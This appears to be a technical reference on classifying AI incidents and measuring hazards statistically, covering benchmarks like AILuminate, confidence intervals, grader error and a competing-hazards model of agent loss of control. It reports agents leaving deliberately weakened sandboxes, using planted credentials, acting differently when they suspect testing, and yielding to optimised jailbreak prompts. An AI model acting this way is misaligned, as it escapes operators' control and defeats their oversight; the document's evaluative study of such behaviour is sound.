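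The weighted figures give partial credit for choosing a neighbouring level, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the engineers' high score seems to result from favourable conditions. They had only four categories, and two of the engineers had labelled a pilot batch, settled their disagreements and revised the rulebook before the main work. The MIT experts had to judge severity, causation and legal category from news reports that were often incomplete.

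The results for language models are encouraging but easy to overrate. In the MIT pilot, the researchers compared each model with the label the two experts had agreed on after discussion, but compared the experts with each other before discussion. An agreed label should contain fewer individual slips, which makes it easier to match. Mengesha and colleagues compared the model with individual people, which is fairer, and the model still scored above the human average on the overall match. However, its kappa on whether a report described the relevant vehicle injury was 0.51, against 0.80 between people. The study's samples were also too small to establish that the model was equivalent to a human annotator.

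Better instructions helped with the EU risk levels. The MIT team had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings and propose five clarifications. Opus 4.6 then reached the human level on all five of the tracker's taxonomies. But the team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to score them. It plans to hold back a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

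The pilot scored the causal taxonomy by simple matching, and every model comfortably beat the human baseline. The 96 per cent calculation shows why that is weak evidence on timing. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in 94 per cent of repeated runs, compared with 69 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, but this consistency adds little evidence of accuracy because a model can repeat an error. In Mylius's spot checks of the earlier classifier, about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

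The MIT taxonomies have had little independent testing. A single reviewer coded each risk in the repository, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. A regulator would need that test before comparing counts from two countries.

### Many taxonomies, one definition?

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that several taxonomies can usefully coexist but that inconsistent definitions cause friction. Taxonomies are used to answer different questions, and a database can apply several to one record. But the definition of "incident" determines what a company must report, so authorities must eventually reconcile conflicting definitions.

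The July tests support the second half of this argument. "Misconfigured task" and "harm issue" are both reasonable labels, and a reader learns more from both than from either alone. The AI Incident Database already hosts the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy alongside the CSET and MIT taxonomies.

The argument is weaker where a category has legal consequences. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure but ten to report a death, so two officials who chose different categories of harm would set different deadlines for the same company. A kappa of 0.56 on the Act's risk levels is tolerable in a research database but worrying in a law, because the level determines which rules a system must meet.

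Different definitions can coexist more easily than Sidhu and colleagues suggest, provided that each record holds enough facts. If a database records whether harm occurred, nearly occurred or could plausibly occur, an analyst can count incidents under both the OECD's definition and the ISO/IEC draft. But an analyst can't count near misses that the database excluded because its definition required harm. The safest course is therefore to collect events under the broadest definition and apply narrower ones afterwards. This leaves more records to check, many of them about events whose importance is unclear.

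Agreeing on a single version therefore matters most for categories that determine which events are recorded or what a company must do. Several versions can coexist without much harm when the categories only describe events already recorded.

### Revising and translating categories

Technology changes faster than most taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a taxonomy of AI methods had been designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) indicates the scale of the problem, although it classifies responses to incidents, not hazards. Existing categories fitted 14,365 of its 23,994 labels, and the other 9,629 (40 per cent) needed new ones.

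Revising a taxonomy can also make incident counts harder to compare over time. The MIT domain taxonomy had 23 subdomains when Mylius described it in April 2025 and now has a 24th, multi-agent risks. A chart of multi-agent incidents based on the original labels would start at zero and then rise, even if their frequency had not changed.

Chin describes risks along seven dimensions that should outlast particular technologies. They include intent, whether one agent or several are involved, and whether the model does harm by succeeding or by failing. Applying the dimensions still requires judgement. For example, Chin classes weapons of mass destruction as having "internalized" reach, meaning the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity, but another annotator might object that most victims of a biological attack would be bystanders.

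Translating old labels into new ones takes less effort than rereading every report, but it works only from finer categories to coarser ones. MIT subdomain 4.2 combines cyberattacks with weapon development and mass harm, while the EU Code separates cyber offence from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a database holds 100 incidents labelled 4.2, an analyst cannot tell from the labels how many are cyber incidents. The analyst can relabel incidents from both EU categories as 4.2 and keep the total, but this loses the distinction between them.

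Many incidents that fit one taxonomy have no matching category in another. A biased hiring tool, for example, falls under the first domain of the MIT taxonomy but under none of the EU Code's four risks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort incidents into a list of security weaknesses, and treated "out of scope" as a correct answer for incidents that fit none of them. Without that option, translating between taxonomies would force the hiring tool into a category where it does not belong. Cause labels also cannot be translated into harm labels, because the same misconfigured task might lead to a data breach, a financial loss or no harm.

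Machine-readable vocabularies make these relationships explicit, so that software can exchange and search records. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two such vocabularies. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines the kinds of information in a risk record and how they relate, and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies terms for filling in the record. A community group at W3C, the web standards body, maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which now includes both. The MIT taxonomy, by contrast, is available as a spreadsheet that a program can open, but it has no formal definition of how its categories relate to those in other taxonomies.

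These vocabularies also need upkeep. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the EU AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024, and amendments took effect in July 2026. They covered only AI systems, because the Act sets a different risk process for general-purpose models, the subject of the EU Code. A shared format does not improve the judgements recorded in it. Two agencies could record the cause of the July tests differently, one as "AI" and the other as "human", and their software would still exchange the records without error.

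Classifying the original reports again avoids the information lost in converting labels between taxonomies, and language models have made this practical. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a model to place risks from the MIT repository, risks that developers had foreseen and incidents from the news in a common taxonomy. It classified each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones. The MIT team plans to reclassify the AI Incident Database with its new model and instructions. Some of the resulting changes will come from the new classifier rather than the incidents, so comparisons between years will need labels from a single classifier.

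## Measuring hazards by testing behaviour

Even a perfectly labelled database contains only the events that somebody noticed and reported, so it cannot show how often a particular system misbehaves. Testers estimate that rate by repeatedly putting the system into a chosen kind of situation and counting how often it misbehaves. Developers and government institutes already publish many such rates, but each depends on how the testers designed the test.

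### The parts of a test

Suppose the company whose AI agent tidies a customer database wants to know how often the agent deletes records it should keep. The company first has to name a property that somebody can observe, such as "deletes a record that the request did not cover", rather than something as vague as "carelessness". It then needs scenarios, perhaps 50 copies of the database with different problems, such as duplicate customers or half-finished orders. In each scenario, the agent receives a prompt (its written instruction) and a set of tools. If the agent has narrower permissions in the test than in real use, the test will miss some of the deletions that matter. Since an agent can act differently each time, the company might run each scenario ten times, for a total of 500 runs.

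A grader decides which runs count as failures. Here the grader could be a simple program that compares the database before and after each run. When the behaviour is a written answer or a long series of actions, the grader is usually a person or another language model that applies written rules.

Finally, a score turns the grader's verdicts into a number. The company could report the share of runs with a wrongful deletion or the average number of records lost per run. An agent that rarely makes a mistake, but wipes a whole table when it does, would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

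The rule for what counts as a success can also change how models compare. ExploitGym tests whether agents can write working attacks on 898 real software flaws. According to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits of the intended kind and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120. Including successes by unintended routes raises the totals to 226 and 210 and cuts the lead from 37 to 16. A defender would probably care about the larger totals, since any successful attack does damage.

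### Capability and propensity

In a capability test, testers remove whatever might limit the model's performance, as AISI did in July by switching off the developers' usual filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's safety report on the model, describes a test of how well it could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The testers used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training because it is less likely to refuse tasks it can do.

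Testers can still fail to draw out an ability. In some of its hacking tests, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that results under this cap understate what recent models can do, and that AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in experiments. A capability score is therefore best read as a minimum, since someone with more money or patience might get a higher score from the same model.

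A single success can also matter more than the average. In the same round of tests, a version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once.

In a propensity test, by contrast, the testers should leave the system's safeguards and instructions as its users will find them. If they push the model towards the behaviour, they measure the effect of the push instead of the model's tendency in ordinary use.

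Some tests measure both capability and propensity. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with a centre at the US standards agency NIST, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 models tested were generally about 50 per cent accurate, which is a capability result. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dual-use, which is a propensity result.

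A propensity score is hard to interpret without a capability score. When MLCommons piloted a test that combined images with text, some models appeared safe only because they misunderstood the request. A more capable successor with the same tendency to comply with dangerous requests it understands would appear less safe.

### AILuminate as a standardised test

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark with 12 categories of hazardous content, is the most developed attempt at a common test for chatbots. MLCommons describes it as primarily a measure of propensity, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for version 1.0.

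The benchmark has two sets of 12,000 prompts each, drawn at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can use the practice set to find problems. MLCommons grades models on the official set and keeps it confidential, because a developer who had seen the prompts could train a model to handle them without making it safer in general. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. When a model runs on its developer's servers, however, the developer receives every prompt the tester sends. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's possible failures.

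Half the prompts imitate naive users who ask for something dangerous outright. The other half imitate users who know a little about AI safety and offer an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. None of the prompts imitate expert attackers. Each test is one prompt and one response, so the benchmark cannot detect hazards that build up over a conversation.

A group of language models grades each response as violating the rules or not. To train some of these graders, MLCommons had three people label each response in a sample and used the majority label. It does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their grades, because a developer could then build the same grader into a chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe.

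The score is the percentage of responses that violate the rules. Every grade except the highest depends on how this score compares with a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores. The last column of the table shows what each grade would require with a hypothetical reference score of 2 per cent.

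| Grade | Rule | Violating responses out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1 per cent or less | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A relative scale shows a buyer how a system compares with what is already available, but it makes grades hard to compare over time. In this example, a chatbot with a 2 per cent rate would be Good, but if better small models later brought the reference down to 0.6 per cent, the same chatbot would be Poor without having changed. The runway code avoids this problem because 6 mm of slush gets code 2 whatever the state of other runways. MLCommons deals with the problem partly by requiring developers to state the benchmark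 version and to label results from retired versions obsolete.

By mid-2026 MLCommons was publishing results in English and French, but the safety test still covered only single exchanges. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models benchmarked across the AILuminate family of tests. One of these is a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons planned to replace the draft with a full version in early 2026, but its website still listed the draft in June. MLCommons warns that the draft's grader error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system has earned an Excellent on the draft or on version 1.0 of the safety test.

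MLCommons (2026) also announced an assurance programme in February, with a simplified risk label for buyers and a testing service for developers. Its draft principles for evaluating agents (2026) would add requirements at successive levels of maturity.

Formal standards are at an earlier stage. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), from the Singaporean agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The standard is meant to make results more reproducible and comparable. MLCommons, which is helping to write it, expects such standards to set broad guidelines, which benchmarks like AILuminate would turn into specific measurements.

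### How many runs are enough?

AISI's July tests found out-of-scope attempts in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2 per cent. Another 122 runs would probably have given a different figure, and a confidence interval indicates how large the effect of chance might be. The Wilson interval suits small samples and low rates. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* a constant equal to 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

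(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 10 out of 122, this gives an interval of 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. If testers repeated the exercise many times under the same conditions, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. That rate applies to AISI's particular mix of seven models. Attempts occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, which gives an interval of 11 to 35 per cent for that model.

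When a test finds no failures, the more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies certainty even after only five runs. A better method finds how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became very unlikely. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

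The five other models in the July tests had 44 clean runs between them, so the upper bound on their combined rate is about 3/44, or 7 per cent. But they averaged only about nine runs each, and the rule of three is less accurate for such small numbers. By the exact calculation, nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent, so this evidence does not justify calling any of these models safe.

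Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. If the database agent makes a wrongful deletion in one job out of 500, a test with 500 runs has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. The company could then claim only that the rate is probably below 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, which is three times the true figure. The same problem affects AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, which requires 0.1 per cent. A system that gave no violating responses to the 1,000 prompts in one category would still have an upper bound of 0.3 per cent.

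Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a new version differs from an old one. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed another of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. If both versions had the same true success rate of 45 per cent, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, and this is a separate reason to think it had improved.

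### Related scenarios

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but testers often write one scenario and produce variants by changing names or wording. A model that fails on one variant will probably fail on the others, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated scenarios.

Statisticians estimate the loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of related runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If a test has 1,000 prompts, made up of ten variants of each of 100 originals, and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about 2.3 times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 were independent. Ghosh and colleagues list this kind of inflation as one way benchmark results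 can be misleading, and suggest reporting how many original prompts each benchmark contains.

The July runs were related in a more unusual way, because later agents used material that an earlier one had left behind. AISI has not published a correlation between runs. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as about 41 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 3 and 21 per cent. Repeating the same scenarios would reduce uncertainty about those scenarios, but not about situations the testers had left out.

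### Errors by the grader

A larger sample does not correct for a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader misses 5 per cent of violating responses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable ones. If a chatbot's true violation rate is 1 per cent, the measured rate will be 0.95 × 1 per cent plus 0.02 × 99 per cent, or 2.9 per cent. Nearly all the error comes from false alarms, because most responses are acceptable. With 12,000 independent prompts, the confidence interval would be roughly 2.6 to 3.2 per cent, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

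Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in AILuminate. They designed the grader to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms. They acknowledge that the resulting error band can span several grades, but argue that the effect on grades is much smaller than it seems because the reference system's score has the same bias.

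That argument is only partly right. Comparing systems preserves their order, but false alarms push the grades towards the middle. With the invented grader above, a reference system whose true rate is 2 per cent would score 3.9 per cent. The chatbot's true rate of 1 per cent is half the reference's, so it should get a Very Good, but its measured ratio is 2.9/3.9, or about 0.76, which gets a Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 6 per cent should get a Poor, but it would score 7.6 per cent, about twice the reference's score, and get a Fair.

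Testers who know the grader's error rates can calculate the true violation rate from the measured one. For this grader, the true rate is (measured rate − 0.02) / 0.93. When violations are rare, the result is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If that rate were 2.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, a measured rate of 2.9 per cent would imply a true rate of about 0.5 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Human reviewers therefore have to check enough acceptable responses to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, as well as the few responses that the grader flagged.

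### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test with thousands of independent runs and a perfect grader can still measure the wrong property. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well language-model benchmarks guard against this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for such benchmarks and found 2,189 candidates. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

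The reviewers found that 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12 per cent chose their test items solely because the data was easy to obtain. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

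These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52). The review also stopped at papers from 2024, and only 8 per cent of the benchmarks it covered were on alignment, so it may not describe the private safety tests that developers run today. Still, its central criticism applies especially strongly to hazard tests, because people disagree more about what is harmful than about whether a sum is correct.

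Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the property precisely, test its components separately and control for other skills the task happens to require. They give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score will not predict how it handles large ones. Similarly, if every scenario in a hazard test involves an obvious trap, the results may not predict how a model behaves when the dangerous action looks like routine work.

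By these standards, AILuminate is strong on definition, since it lists acceptable and unacceptable responses for each category. It is weaker on realism, because contractors wrote the prompts and none came from real users. It is also of limited use for predicting injury or loss. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. A Good grade is evidence about what a chatbot writes, but the harm that follows depends on who reads it and what they do.

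Later work tries to quantify construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from two old requirements in psychology. Results from tests of the same property should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from results of tests of other properties (discriminant validity). The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, in which an AI model's score on a test is λθ + ε, where θ is the hidden property, λ is how strongly the test reflects it, and ε is everything else that affects the score. If scores are standardised and two tests each have a λ of 0.8, their results should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 across models. A correlation near zero would mean that at least one test measures something else.

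*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, works at a finer scale, auditing benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities each question measures. Both methods were designed for capabilities. Applying them to propensities would be harder because a propensity may appear only under certain conditions, so a weak correlation between two tests could mean that the conditions differed.

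### A score belongs to a configuration

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has more permissive ones and is open only to vetted users. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* reports that the earlier Mythos 5 often succeeded in tests of offensive hacking, whereas Fable 5 with its safeguards active showed almost none of the same behaviour. A single hacking score for both products would therefore be badly wrong for one of them.

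Safeguards can change which model answers a request. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when it blocks a biology request, Opus 5 does. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so a tester who compared the two would be measuring changes in both the filters and the model.

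Test results depend just as much on the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by the company PRISM Eval, which used software to search for prompts that would make a model misbehave. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others, so a fixed list of attacks may favour models that happen to resist it. In MLCommons's jailbreak tests, each of 39 models did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test.

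An agent's test results also depend on its tools and surrounding software. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits using Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 produced 120 using OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each count reflects both the model and its software, so the counts do not show how the models would compare in identical software.

Testers do not always receive the version that the public will use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests of Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Those results may overstate the hazard to ordinary customers, but they are useful to anyone who plans to run the model without those safeguards.

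MLCommons sensibly addresses this problem by barring developers who advertise an AILuminate result from changing the weights, the safety features or the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation). If they add a new system prompt, they must describe the system as untested. Most companies that build products on a purchased model write their own system prompt, so few of them could rely on the original developer's grade under this rule.

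### What the Mythos 5.2 sandbox rates show

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 illustrate what a reader can and cannot infer from a published rate. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine an agent, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which were impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox. The table gives two intervals for each rate. The first assumes that each model had 1,800 independent runs, and the second assumes that, because scenarios were related, those runs provided only as much information as 180 independent runs.

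| Model | Rate | 95% interval, 1,800 independent runs | 95% interval, equivalent of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4–4.0% | 1.4–6.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6–4.2% | 1.5–7.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.2–6.2% | 2.7–9.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 19–23% | 16–28% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 37–41% | 32–46% |

In this test, Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, at 3.1 per cent compared with 39 per cent. That drop is far too large to be due to sampling error, even on the pessimistic assumption. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is only about four scenarios in 1,800, so the two models are effectively tied.

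These figures do not estimate how often a model breaks out in ordinary use. Most real tasks have a legitimate solution and most real sandboxes have no deliberate holes, which suggests that the rate in ordinary use is lower. But an agent at work might find routes that the testers never thought of, and the score may not capture other kinds of out-of-scope behaviour. The rates also do not measure the ability to escape, since a model may be able to do something it seldom does.

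The figures are also not comparable with AISI's, because the tasks, the barriers and the definition of a failure were different. Mythos 5 made out-of-scope attempts in 21 per cent of AISI's July runs and used outside resources in 39 per cent of Anthropic's scenarios, but these rates do not contradict each other. Mythos 5.1 scored 21 per cent in Anthropic's test, which does not mean it would behave like Mythos 5 in AISI's.

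The cause of the improvement is less clear. Mythos 5.2 may have become more respectful of boundaries in general, or it may have learned to avoid this particular kind of escape. A model that gave up sooner on impossible tasks would also get a low score. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by adding scenarios that have a difficult but legitimate solution and checking whether the model still finds it. Evaluation awareness could also explain the improvement. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

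## Estimating an autonomous agent's hazard per attempt

An agent that keeps trying after a setback has more chances to do something its operator has not authorised. A rate per run, such as Mythos 5's 21 per cent in AISI's July tests, therefore depends on how long the testers let each run last. A rate per attempt would be easier to apply to other tests, but testers can estimate it only if they record what happened at each step of a run.

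### Why step limits make rates hard to compare

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a simulated user pressures an agent to overstep its authority. The same 180 scenarios produced unsafe behaviour in 43.3 per cent of runs with a limit of 4 turns and 49.4 per cent with a limit of 10. If two laboratories each reported one of these figures, a reader might conclude that the laboratory with the higher figure had tested less safe agents.

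Converting both figures to a rate per turn does not solve the problem. If the agents had the same chance of a first unsafe act in every turn, and runs ended in no other way, 43.3 per cent over four turns would mean 13 per cent per turn. By the tenth turn, 76 per cent of runs would be unsafe, far more than the benchmark found. The difference may arise because some runs ended early for other reasons, or because the agents that resisted for four turns were the hardest to push into an unsafe act. The two totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

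The same limit can affect models very differently. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a 20-step limit cut off Claude Opus 5 in 0.5 per cent of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2 per cent. Doubling the limit raised Gemini's pass rate from 3 to 13 per cent and Opus 5's by only 1.8 percentage points. Statisticians call a run that reaches the limit "censored", because the event of interest had not happened by then but might have happened later. Recording such runs as failures, or as safe, hides the fact that their eventual outcome is unknown.

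### Bouke's competing-hazards model

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, was designed for censored data. Unlike the hazards defined at the start of this reference, its "hazard" is the probability that the event happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung applied the method to agents in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026). They tracked one kind of event, an agent's first claim of a reward it would have done better to wait for, and censored runs at step 20.

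Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a version with several kinds of event. An agent makes up to *K* attempts, its budget. Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways, and otherwise the agent continues:

- authorised completion, with probability *s*;
- safe stopping, with probability *g*, when the agent reports that the task is infeasible or hands it to a human, and takes no further action;
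- an out-of-scope effect, with probability *e*, when an action changes something outside what the operator has sanctioned.

Suppose the company's database agent has to merge duplicate customer records, but one of the files is locked. It might find an authorised way to open the file, report the problem, or get in with a password that a colleague left in a shared folder. These outcomes compete because only one can come first. An agent that finishes or gives up quickly has little time to go out of scope.

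### The agent's disposition and the environment's barriers

Bouke splits the third probability into two factors, *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and *b* is the chance that the environment lets such an attempt take effect.

If the database agent tries the colleague's password in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the password works 10 times, then *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.01. Another company's agent might try a password in 10 of 1,000 attempts and succeed every time, which also makes *e* 0.01. The two agents look equally hazardous, but on a system where every password works, the first agent's *e* would rise to 0.05 if its disposition stayed the same, while the second agent's would remain at 0.01.

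To estimate the two parts, testers have to count the 40 attempts that the environment blocked as well as the 10 that worked. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts prohibited operations whether they succeed, fail or are blocked, which gives information about *a* but not *b*. Bouke found two studies that reported both attempts and successes, but per run rather than per attempt. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent. In the other, they attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Agents tried about equally often in the two studies, but the second environment stopped them far more often.

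The split does not cleanly divide responsibility between developer and operator. Bouke notes that *a* depends on what the environment offers and which attempts it has already blocked, while *b* depends on which route the agent chooses. In the July tests, a member of the public suspected that an agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent could have raised *b* in the same environment.

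Even so, the product explains why removing either part can be enough to prevent loss of control. Bouke cites *The Missing Boundary*, an experiment that varied whether the agent's constraints had weakened and whether it had an opportunity to act unsafely. Loss of control occurred in 55 per cent of runs when both conditions held, in 9 per cent under one other combination, and in none under the remaining two.

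### From one attempt to a whole run

Let *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* be the total chance that an attempt ends the run, and suppose for now that these probabilities never change and that no monitor can shut the agent down. The run is still going before attempt *t* with probability (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1), so it ends in an out-of-scope effect at exactly that attempt with probability *e*(1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1). Adding these terms for attempts 1 to *K* gives a geometric series, whose sum is

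*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*)[1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

This is the probability of an out-of-scope effect within the budget. As the budget grows, the probability approaches *e*/*h*, the share of all endings that are out of scope.

With *K* = 10, *g* = 0 and *e* = *s* = 0.01, *h* is 0.02 and *F* is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 0.0915, which Bouke prints as 0.092. If *e* and *s* are both 0.10, *F* rises to 0.446. In both cases the agent is as likely to finish as to go out of scope, but in the second it does one or the other much sooner. Reporting only the ratio of completions to out-of-scope effects would hide this difference.

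An operator can also work backwards from the largest probability it will accept, ε. If ε is below *e*/*h*, the largest permissible budget is ln(1 − ε*h*/*e*)/ln(1 − *h*), rounded down. For *e* = *s* = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this gives 5.2 before rounding, so the agent may make five attempts. The probability is 4.8 per cent at five attempts and 5.7 per cent at six. With *e* = *s* = 0.10, the probability exceeds ε after a single attempt.

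The table starts from *e* = *s* = 0.01 and *g* = 0 and changes one thing at a time. All the probabilities are illustrative. The last column assumes that 20 agents work independently and that none stops when another finishes.

| Case | One agent, 10 attempts | One agent, 100 attempts | One agent, no limit | At least one of 20 agents, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9.1% | 43% | 50% | 85% |
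| Halve *a* or *b* | 4.7% | 26% | 33% | 62% |
| Raise *g* to 0.05 | 7.4% | 14% | 14% | 78% |
| Raise *g* to 0.10 | 6.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 71% |
| Impossible task (*s* = 0) | 9.6% | 63% | 100% | 87% |

Over 10 attempts, halving the agent's disposition or the environment's permissiveness lowers the probability more than raising *g* to 0.10 does. Over 100 attempts, raising *g* has the larger effect, because an agent that gives up cannot use the rest of its budget. If *g* reached 0.18, the probability would stay below 5 per cent however large the budget. A short test may therefore understate how much an agent's willingness to stop reduces the hazard.

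An agent that never stops and cannot finish its task will eventually go out of scope if it has any constant chance per attempt of doing so. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates this situation with hacking tasks that can only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. The models it tested went out of scope in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs.

The figure for 20 agents comes from 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. It is much higher than the 49 per cent the formula gives for a single agent with all 200 attempts. A single agent's run ends when it completes the task, whereas in a group the other agents continue after one has completed it.

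### Estimating the hazards from logs

Hazards may change from one attempt to the next, so Bouke recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which does not assume they are constant. At each attempt, the analyst divides the number of runs that go out of scope by the number still in progress, then multiplies this by the share of all runs that had survived until then. The sum of these products is the cumulative probability of going out of scope. If 10 of 100 runs go out of scope at the first attempt and another 10 finish, 80 continue. If 8 of those go out of scope at the second attempt, the cumulative probability is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18.

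The better-known Kaplan–Meier method would overstate the risk if the analyst treated completed runs as censored, because censoring implies that a finished agent could still have gone out of scope later. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (2026) explains this problem for events of any kind. With *e* = *s* = 0.10 and 10 attempts, the method would give a risk of 65 per cent instead of the correct 45 per cent.

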